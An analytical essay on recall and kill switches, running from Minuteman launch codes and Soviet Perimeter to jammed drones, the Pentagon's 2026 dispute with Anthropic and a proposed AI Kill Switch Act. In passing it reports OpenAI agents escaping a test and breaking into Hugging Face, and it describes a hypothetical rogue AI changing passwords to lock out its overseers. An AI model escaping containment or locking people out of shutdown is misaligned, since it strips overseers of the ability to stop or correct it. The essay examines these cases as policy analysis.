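According to Blair, the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles gave no protection until 1977. He says crews could fire only if a panel in the launch centre showed the code, but the code was 00000000 and the panel already showed it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman. The technical manuals support Blair's account. The 1973 edition sets the panel to eight zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. A step for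 inserting a code first appears in the 1978 edition.

The change that provided a real safeguard came 15 years after the missile, as a by-product of a programme to save money. SAC wanted fewer crews, which meant that each would go on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep. The officer who was awake could then have misused the launch controls. To prevent this, SAC removed the code from the launch centre and sent it with the order to fire, according to its own history for 1977.

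The Navy resisted permissive action links, locks that need a code from outside, for longer. Its submarines run little risk of capture, carry no foreign crews and are hard to reach by radio, so such a lock could leave them unable to fire. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involve most of the crew, and later added a control system of its own. The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were "implacably opposed" to permissive action links. They also disliked his destruct link, but some preferred it if they had to choose. The destruct link would act only after launch, so it would not prevent a commander from firing, as a lock can.

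Both the locks and the Fail Safe procedure require an order to proceed instead of relying on an order to stop. An enemy therefore cannot halt an attack by forging a stop order, and the weapons are not used if no order arrives. However, an enemy can prevent the force from attacking by killing the people who would send the order, which Soviet planners came to fear.

### Machines that would launch without their leaders

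Before Herman Kahn popularised the image of the driver throwing away his steering wheel, he had described an extreme version of the same idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer deep underground, connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device and nobody could intervene.

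Kahn meant this "Doomsday Machine" as a test of what people want from a deterrent. It would be ideal if frightening an enemy were all that mattered, because the threat would be frightening, certain and easy to understand. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. Few people who heard the idea wanted to build one, which he took as evidence that they also cared about what happens when deterrence fails.

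The Soviet Union later built the Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which superficially resembles the machine. Its details weaken the case, mentioned earlier, for treating it as a precedent for threats that are credible because nobody can easily override them. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system did nothing until someone switched it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the Soviet leadership. It passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker only if that link was dead.

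A person remained in the Soviet launch chain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man with a launch button, while other accounts mention three officers. It is less certain whether a fully automatic version also existed. In interviews for a Pentagon contractor in the early 1990s, General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that an automatic trigger was deployed, for use only in a crisis. Danilevich and the other officials were all speaking from memory about a secret system. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), who published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, do not resolve the contradiction.

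Perimeter was also a poor bargaining device, because the Soviets did not announce it. A secret threat cannot deter anyone, as characters in *Dr. Strangelove* point out about the film's doomsday machine. The nuclear scholar Bruce Blair described Perimeter to American newspaper readers in 1993, but few people had heard of it even in 2009, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson discussed it on the radio station KPBS.

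Thompson gave two explanations, reported in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The Soviets feared that the Americans would find a way to disable Perimeter if they knew about it. They had also built it "to deter themselves". A leader who received an uncertain warning and believed an attack would destroy his chance to respond had a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because nothing would happen if the warning was false, and somebody would retaliate if it was true, even if he was dead.

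If that was the purpose, Perimeter resembled the bomber procedure in letting leaders delay an irreversible decision without losing their forces. Much of the evidence for the Soviet motive comes from people who helped build or run the system and may have wanted to present it favorably. But the system's secrecy fits their account better than it fits a wish to frighten Washington.

### An experiment with automated threats

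Since no country is known to have used an automated launch system to put pressure on another, Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warns NATO not to attack his troops with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked anyway, and said whether they would support the attack.

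Participants then read a second version of the scenario, in which Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear strike. Some read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would launch a weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order. In the automated case, they also confirmed that the system was on.

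The researchers ran this survey with 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the February survey, they removed the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In October 2024 they gave the revised version to 117 members of parliament (MPs), who each read both nuclear threats in random order.

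Explicit threats worked better than vague ones in every sample. In the first survey, the share of people who thought a nuclear strike was more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and the share willing to defy Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The added effect of automation was less consistent.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would strike | Opposition to defying the threat | Fear of an accidental strike |
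|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Higher (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (0.56 points) | Higher by 0.18 on a 7-point scale | No significant difference |

*The effect of an automated threat compared with one that leaves the decision to Putin, from Schwartz and Horowitz.*

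The MPs' answers are the most relevant, since politicians would make the decision, but also the hardest to interpret. MPs put the chance of a strike at just under 40%, about the same whether a person or a machine controlled the weapons. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason with, or that they found it easier to justify backing down from one. With only 117 respondents and a small shift on the scale, the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a strategy on it.

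The design also tested automation under favorable conditions. In Schelling's theory, a commitment works only if the opponent can see it and believes in it, and in the survey Britain's own intelligence agencies vouched for the system. A real government would have to judge from incomplete evidence whether a secret computer was running and whether Putin had kept an override. As the theory predicts, automation had a clearer effect on willingness to back down in the 2023 survey, which came closest to ruling out an override, than in the survey that left that possibility open. However, the surveys also differed in timing and respondents.

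Respondents in the public samples reacted to explicit nuclear threats by favouring higher military spending and opposing nuclear disarmament more strongly. A country that gains leverage from such a threat may therefore face a better-armed opponent later. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen this reaction in the first survey.

### What carries over to AI agents

The bomber procedure is the easiest to apply to AI agents. An agent's owner could have it pause at set points unless it receives a signed order to proceed, so an attacker would gain nothing by forging a stop order. A bomber without orders can fly home, but an agent that halts during a payment or surgery may cause harm, so the procedure suits agents that can wait safely. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) draws on nuclear safeguards of this kind for automated armies.

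Power's worry about a single stolen code is more serious for AI agents, because a developer could have millions of copies of one agent in use that all obey the same stop key. Frankel's remedy of separate codes for separate groups would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also make stopping every copy slower.

During the Cold War, two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons and could negotiate directly, as they did in 1971. Each new weapon took years to build, which left time to argue about locks and to fit them late, as SAC did with the Minuteman. AI agents, by contrast, have thousands of owners, who can copy them in minutes and change their software overnight. These owners can repair a weak recall channel much faster than an air force could, but they can also delete one just as fast, before a rival or regulator notices.

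Nuclear weapons also sit idle almost all the time, so a lock that keeps a warhead inert costs its owner almost nothing on an ordinary day, while a company loses money whenever a stop order, real or forged, interrupts a working agent. But the company will learn from daily experience how often its stop channel fails or is attacked. SAC never learned how well a missile destruct code would have withstood Soviet spies, because it made its decision without trying one.

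## Do armed forces want AI agents that cannot be recalled?

Every day in the war in Ukraine, each army attacks the channels that the other uses to recall its drones. If such attacks drive owners to give up recall, this war is the most likely place to see it.

### Drones under jamming

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio, using video transmitted from its camera. Both armies jam the radio signals, which also fade when the drone drops behind trees or buildings near its target, so the pilot often loses the link in the last seconds of an attack. In a February 2025 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence institute in London, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of such Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming.

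One answer is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and a small computer on the drone follows it and completes the dive even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7.

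That is a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack alone. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That would have been enough for less than 1% of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. The share may be much higher now.

Terminal guidance doesn't remove the recall channel, however. The pilot can still break off the attack while the link works. Once the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can recall the drone, with or without the kit. By fitting the kit, the army changes what the drone does when it loses the link, so that it carries on with the attack instead of crashing.

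An army can easily accept the drawback of that change for a cheap weapon on a short flight. Suppose it sends out 100 drones, and the kit raises the number of hits from 15 to 75. Suppose also that the pilot would have wanted to call off one of the 100 attacks after losing contact. The army gets 60 more hits and one strike that it regrets. It will accept that trade unless the harm from the one mistake outweighs the value of the 60 extra hits, which it might if the drone hit an ambulance.

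Armies have also responded to jamming by keeping the link to the pilot where they can. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often 10 to 20 kilometres long, which carries the picture and the commands. Radio jamming does not affect it. Both armies adopted these drones widely even though the spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone carries less explosive. They wanted the fibre mainly for aiming, but it also lets the pilot steer the drone away from the target at any point before impact.

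Some weapons first built without a link to an operator have even gained one in later versions. Russia's long-range Geran drones, based on the Iranian Shahed, at first flew only to fixed coordinates. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage and found that some carried cameras and radio modems, which let an operator steer them towards moving targets. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes Israel's Harpy as a drone that finds enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them without an operator's approval. Its maker later built a successor, the Harop, with a video link through which an operator can abort the attack and send the drone back to circling.

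In these cases, armies lost the ability to recall when they lost the link, and they paid to restore the link where they could. None of these cases shows an army removing a working link because the enemy might use it.

### What American policy requires

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft, if it lost contact, not choose targets that an operator had not already selected. The January 2023 edition requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The directive also includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended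 ways.

These rules still allow attacks that nobody can stop. A drone that loses its link may strike the target its pilot has already chosen, and the weapon's own software enforces limits on time or area without an outside order. These limits substitute for recall and are set in advance, much like David Danks's proposal to move the human decision to the start of a mission. The limits fail if the situation changes within the permitted time and area.

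Countries may feel the most pressure to use such weapons when a mistake would matter most. Leys cites Paul Scharre, a weapons analyst who helped write the directive. Scharre argues that countries normally wary of autonomous weapons are more likely to deploy them in a crisis, to keep soldiers out of danger. If such a weapon then fires on a legitimate target when its commander did not want a fight, it may start the war that both sides were trying to avoid.

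### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that a stop switch controlled by the supplier of an AI model was a danger to national security.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. The contract terms forbade use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

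In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

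Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it a day later.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a memorandum, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon repeated the argument in a court filing in March. According to the filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the company might do this if it felt that someone was crossing its "red lines".

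Two incidents made this fear more concrete. In the first, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic put before the court linked the questions to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. But nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and the record contains no attempt to interfere with it.

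Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March. In its April brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) argued that once Claude was running on classified systems, the company had "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". It added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the software, instead of arguing about the contract in public.

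The technical evidence in the California case supports the claim about access. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model does not change. The company cannot see users' instructions. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To alter the model, the company would have to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before deploying it.

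The government's argument shifted as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the Pentagon's true concern was a poisoned update, not real-time access.

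### Two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that many suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings its users cannot inspect. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation became final, saying that the two sides were very close to a contract.

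The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

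Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a supply chain risk too.

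Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

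### Whose switch the Pentagon minded

The Pentagon objected that a private company might stop the model against the military's wishes. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon never asked during the dispute for a model that the military itself could not stop.

The government also quickly used its own power to stop Claude. Within about a week of the president's order, the personnel office had blocked access, the Treasury had removed the models from its systems, and officials at Homeland Security had told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. Like the owners Vermeer described, it could stop the system, but doing so had drawbacks.

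The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare concerned what the Pentagon might use Claude for, and was not a recall channel either. The Pentagon could have dropped it and still required that its officers be able to call off any weapon. In practice, weapons that choose their own targets often cannot be recalled, as with a jammed drone, but a commander can have a weapon that chooses its own targets and can still be recalled.

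The case does give rivals bidding for military work a reason to build products they cannot stop, because Anthropic's best defence was that it could not stop Claude even if it wanted to. Schelling's truck driver was protected in a similar way by a sign saying that he could not open the lock. But this defence did not satisfy the D.C. Circuit, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and only Anthropic could make them. A supplier that gives up all access to a model it has delivered can still have power over the customer through its control of the next version.

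If suppliers do give up access and a deployed model turns out to have a dangerous fault, the supplier can warn the customer but cannot shut the model down. Stopping it then depends on the customer's own off switch, and on whether the people who control that switch understand the fault.

Three months after calling a supplier's ability to switch off its models a danger, the US government relied on that ability itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department used export-control law to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The order could work only because Anthropic ran those models on servers it controlled. The government's two positions are compatible if it wants to decide for itself when a model is stopped.

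### Why commanders want to be obeyed

Torges, writing for the research group Forethought, gives a general reason to expect commanders to keep control. He divides the safeguards that nuclear states developed into those that protect a commander and those that constrain one. Authentication protects the commander by ensuring that the force acts only on genuine orders, and so does limiting how much of the force any one hacked system can reach. Rules that require a second person's consent, or that let subordinates refuse an illegal order, constrain the commander. Torges expects militaries to adopt the protective safeguards readily and resist the constraining ones, because the commander usually has to agree to a safeguard.

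A recall channel that only the commander can use is a protective safeguard, because it adds to what the commander can do. If a supplier, a court or an allied government controls the channel, it constrains the commander. On this reasoning, armed forces will keep their own recall channels and try to remove any that others control, which fits the Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic. It also fits American officers' long resistance to permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons whose codes were held by someone above them.

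The argument is incomplete because protection and recall can conflict. A commander who limits how far one hacked system can reach also makes it slower to stop the whole force, as with Frankel's divided missile codes. Command also involves a chain of people, who may disagree about recall. A president may want the option to recall a submarine drone up to the last minute, while its captain would prefer that no one could interfere once the attack has begun.

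Torges worries more about machines that obey too well. Armies have always relied on subordinates to question orders that make no sense in local conditions, delay reckless ones and refuse plainly illegal ones. He already sees machines replacing these subordinates in plans for a crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones instead of human wingmen. If machines replace people at each level, a single hacker, plotter or faulty system at the top could misdirect a large part of the force. He argues that competition speeds this up, because an army may have to automate if its opponent does. Rivalry therefore does push armies towards autonomy, but the force he describes is one that its leader, or anyone who successfully impersonates the leader, can stop with a single order.

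A human check matters most when commanders have lost contact with their forces, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By Leys's account, its officers had heard nothing from their commanders for two days and thought that war might have begun. They carried a nuclear torpedo and had authority to fire it without asking Moscow, which could not have recalled them. They did not fire it because the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, had to agree and refused. A machine with the same authority and no contact with its commanders would need software that could refuse as he did, and by Torges's reasoning commanders have little wish to include it.

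### Turning up autonomy as a signal

Commanders might still give up control on purpose to frighten an opponent. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, studied this in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced China and North Korea, with advanced autonomous systems on every side.

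Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some used the setting to show resolve. This was only a partial commitment, because a player who had raised the autonomy could lower it again. The speed of the machines also led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, which is close to Leys's point about robots as tripwires.

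The game's designers ran it once, with systems that did not exist, and presented it as exploratory. It can suggest that people will think of using autonomy as a threat, but not how often real commanders would do so or whether the threat would work. The later survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz had far larger samples and tested an automated nuclear threat directly. But neither study measured how much a commander would sacrifice to keep an override, which is what matters for whether armed forces will give it up.

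### Switches in exported weapons

Governments have a motive to keep a way of disabling weapons they give to others. In 2014, after Islamic State fighters had captured American equipment in Iraq, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed building kill switches into military weapons so that enemies who captured them could not use them. Schneier (2014) shared the proposal on his security blog in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, and most readers who replied disliked it.

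Their main objection was hacking. One reader predicted that an enemy would eventually learn to imitate the kill order, through a design flaw, a bribe or a break-in at the manufacturer. The trick would work once and do great damage, and the surviving troops would then disable the switches in their own weapons. This is the clearest statement of the security motive for a lock, and in it the decision is made by frightened soldiers in the field rather than a developer or a ministry. Another reader expected captors to bypass the switch, since they would have the weapon and plenty of time.

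A third objection concerned a missile that would use satellite navigation to check that it was in a permitted area before firing. A cheap jammer, which can be bought at a truck stop, would block the signal. If the missile refused to fire without a signal, the enemy could disarm it from a distance. If it fired anyway, a thief with a jammer could use it outside the permitted area, for example in New Jersey.

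These were blog comments, not findings, and they applied best to rifles and simple missiles. One reader pointed out that a switch would be much harder to bypass in a weapon that needs a lot of software to work, such as the F-35 fighter. The reader also asked which country would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm at will.

In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, F-35 buyers were seriously concerned about American control of the aircraft, and rumours spread in Europe that Washington could switch it off remotely. The F-35 programme office said that no kill switch existed, and the Belgian and Swiss authorities gave similar assurances. Foreign air forces still depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. Without these, a fleet would keep flying for a while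 but become steadily less useful, so a buyer who wants to be free of the supplier's control needs another source for all three.

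## Do shutdown laws and remote switches drive AI customers towards systems no one else can stop?

Foreign air forces worry that Washington could remotely disable their F-35s. Companies that rent AI agents from American developers have more reason to worry about a remote shutdown. A developer can cut off its customers at any time, and in June 2026 the US government caused one developer to withdraw two models from everyone. A month later, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require the largest providers to keep the ability to cut customers off and would let the government order them to use it. Critics responded that customers would look for systems outside American control.

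### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

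Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. They also include a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

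After determining that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore wait a week for the department's answer to a mistaken order, although it could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets out no procedure for turning a system back on.

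Penalties run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford either penalty for long. A company earning $50 billion a year could defy an order for about 15% of its daily revenue, though the attorney general could also take it to court.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and to a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill fits neither incident well. The government acted in June because of a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards, and that method would probably not count as a covered incident under the bill if it had harmed nobody.

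The Hugging Face breach began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this exclusion and adds that the breach involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

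In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that a Republican senator was planning his own shutdown bill and that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

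### No duty to secure the switch

The bill does not require companies to protect the switch from unauthorised people. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies would not have to follow them. CISA could also publish them as late as 90 days after the rule that requires the switch.

The reporting duty has a similar gap. It covers interference with a genuine shutdown order but does not list forged orders. If an intruder shut down a company's model, the company would apparently not have to tell the department under this law. Officials might try to close the gap when they write the rules, since they must consider the danger of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

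The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. Once a company said it had carried out an order, officials would have to verify that it had. They could investigate earlier but would not have to.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This bill at least names an official and sets conditions for an order. It does much less to prevent anyone else from gaining access to the switch.

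### Is a required switch a backdoor?

In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary for the news site CyberScoop, O'Grady (2026) calls the switch a backdoor, meaning a vulnerability that engineers create on purpose. He expects attackers to look for it and defenders to usually lose. He argues that because agents are moving into banking, power grids and water systems, the law would build a point of failure into much of the American economy.

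Two other critics, Bambauer and Nguyen, make a related case in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people in charge. They argue that a switch would not solve that problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Their scenario is a good argument against a stop that depends on a password the agent can change, but a weaker one against a stop that acts where the agent has no access, such as the building's power supply.

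O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while still letting the government decrypt them. With each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if a 16-bit checksum in that block was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make an encrypted call that the government could not decrypt.

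O'Grady writes that the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor. However, Blaze's attack let users lock the government out, and didn't let outsiders listen in. Locking the government out is closer to blocking a recall order than to forging one. The precedent therefore supports the worry that customers who dislike a government switch will find a way to disable it, which is different from O'Grady's worry.

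The Clipper Chip's commercial failure is better evidence for O'Grady. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which published his earlier criticism of a similar proposal for computer chips. But phone makers were free to leave the Clipper Chip out, and buyers could choose other encryption. The AI Kill Switch Act would bind every company above its thresholds, so customers could not avoid it by switching to a rival of the same size.

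The bill also mostly requires a shutdown ability that already exists. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls or rents, so the provider can already turn it off, as can an intruder with the right administrator's account. The law would add to the danger only if it made companies build a faster or more centralized shutdown mechanism than they have now, or helped attackers find the controls.

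The earlier comparison of losses suggests how much extra risk of hostile stops would be acceptable. It assumed a 0.5% chance of needing recall, $200 million at stake in the accident and $5 million lost in a hostile stop. On those figures, making recall one percentage point more reliable is worth $10,000, while one more percentage point of risk from hostile stops costs $50,000. A required switch would be worthwhile only if it added at least five points of reliability for each point of risk. If the accident threatened $2 billion, half a point of reliability would be enough. Much of the dispute between the sponsors and their critics depends on the size of the accident they have in mind.

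O'Grady also concedes that the Clipper Chip endangered the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. Nobody can take back a stolen message, and its owner may never learn of the theft. A forged stop is easier to recover from, because customers notice the outage immediately and the provider can usually end it. Even a short outage could still harm a hospital or a power grid that depends on the agent from minute to minute, so the bill requires officials to consider moving such customers to a backup or an earlier version of the system.

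O'Grady also asks what foreign government would want American agents if their developers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. But Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". Neither man offers sales figures. They may both be right about different buyers. An American hospital may like a supplier that can halt a faulty agent, while a European ministry may ask who can give that supplier orders.

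### What customers did after the June withdrawal

O'Grady's prediction had a partial test before the bill existed. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, both American and foreign customers lost access. The order that led to the withdrawal covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Perez. The public got Fable 5 back 19 days after the withdrawal.

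European politicians reacted within a day, some by calling for investment in homegrown technology (Euronews, 2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used its "kill switch" on foreign access for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, took the same view in *Dependence Day?* (2026) and urged European states and companies to make reducing their dependence a priority. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, demanded an immediate summit.

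These were demands for money, plans and meetings, and none named a company or ministry that had dropped Anthropic or moved its work to a model on its own machines. Electron Libre, a French publication, noted that the European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty only days before the withdrawal. It argued that Europe had plenty of plans but lacked the technology to stop depending on decisions made elsewhere.

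The lack of visible departures is weak evidence against O'Grady. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few customers could have built anything important on it. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and both withdrawn models were back before most large organisations could have finished choosing a new supplier. A month-long loss of a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be a much better test.

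Customers also had few alternatives. Which pressures a customer escapes by switching depends on what it buys instead, and another American supplier would have been open to the same pressure. Later that month OpenAI delayed the release of GPT 5.6 at the government's request, complying under protest, according to Perez.

| What the customer uses | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|
| An American hosted model | The provider, possibly on American orders |
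| A hosted model from another country | That provider, possibly on its own government's orders |
| A downloaded model on a rented server | The cloud company |
| A downloaded model on the customer's own machines | Nobody, short of seizing the machines or cutting the power |

In every row, the customer can still stop its own agent.

Downloaded models make recall harder for society as a whole. The provider of a hosted model can stop every copy at once if the model has a dangerous fault, but if 10,000 customers each run their own copy, every one of them has to learn of the fault and act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover most of these customers, because they don't offer the model to others. A bank, for example, might run it only for its own staff. A developer that publishes a model for download but doesn't host it also seems to fall outside the Act's definition, although officials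 would have to consider how developers release their models when they revise the rules.

The bill therefore leaves customers a lawful way out. Whether they take it depends on how much worse the alternative is. If a hosted agent is worth 100 a day to a customer and a weaker model on the customer's own machines is worth 90, the customer loses 3,650 by running the weaker model all year. A 19-day outage of the hosted agent loses it only 1,900, so the customer does better to stay unless it expects more than about 36 days of outages a year.

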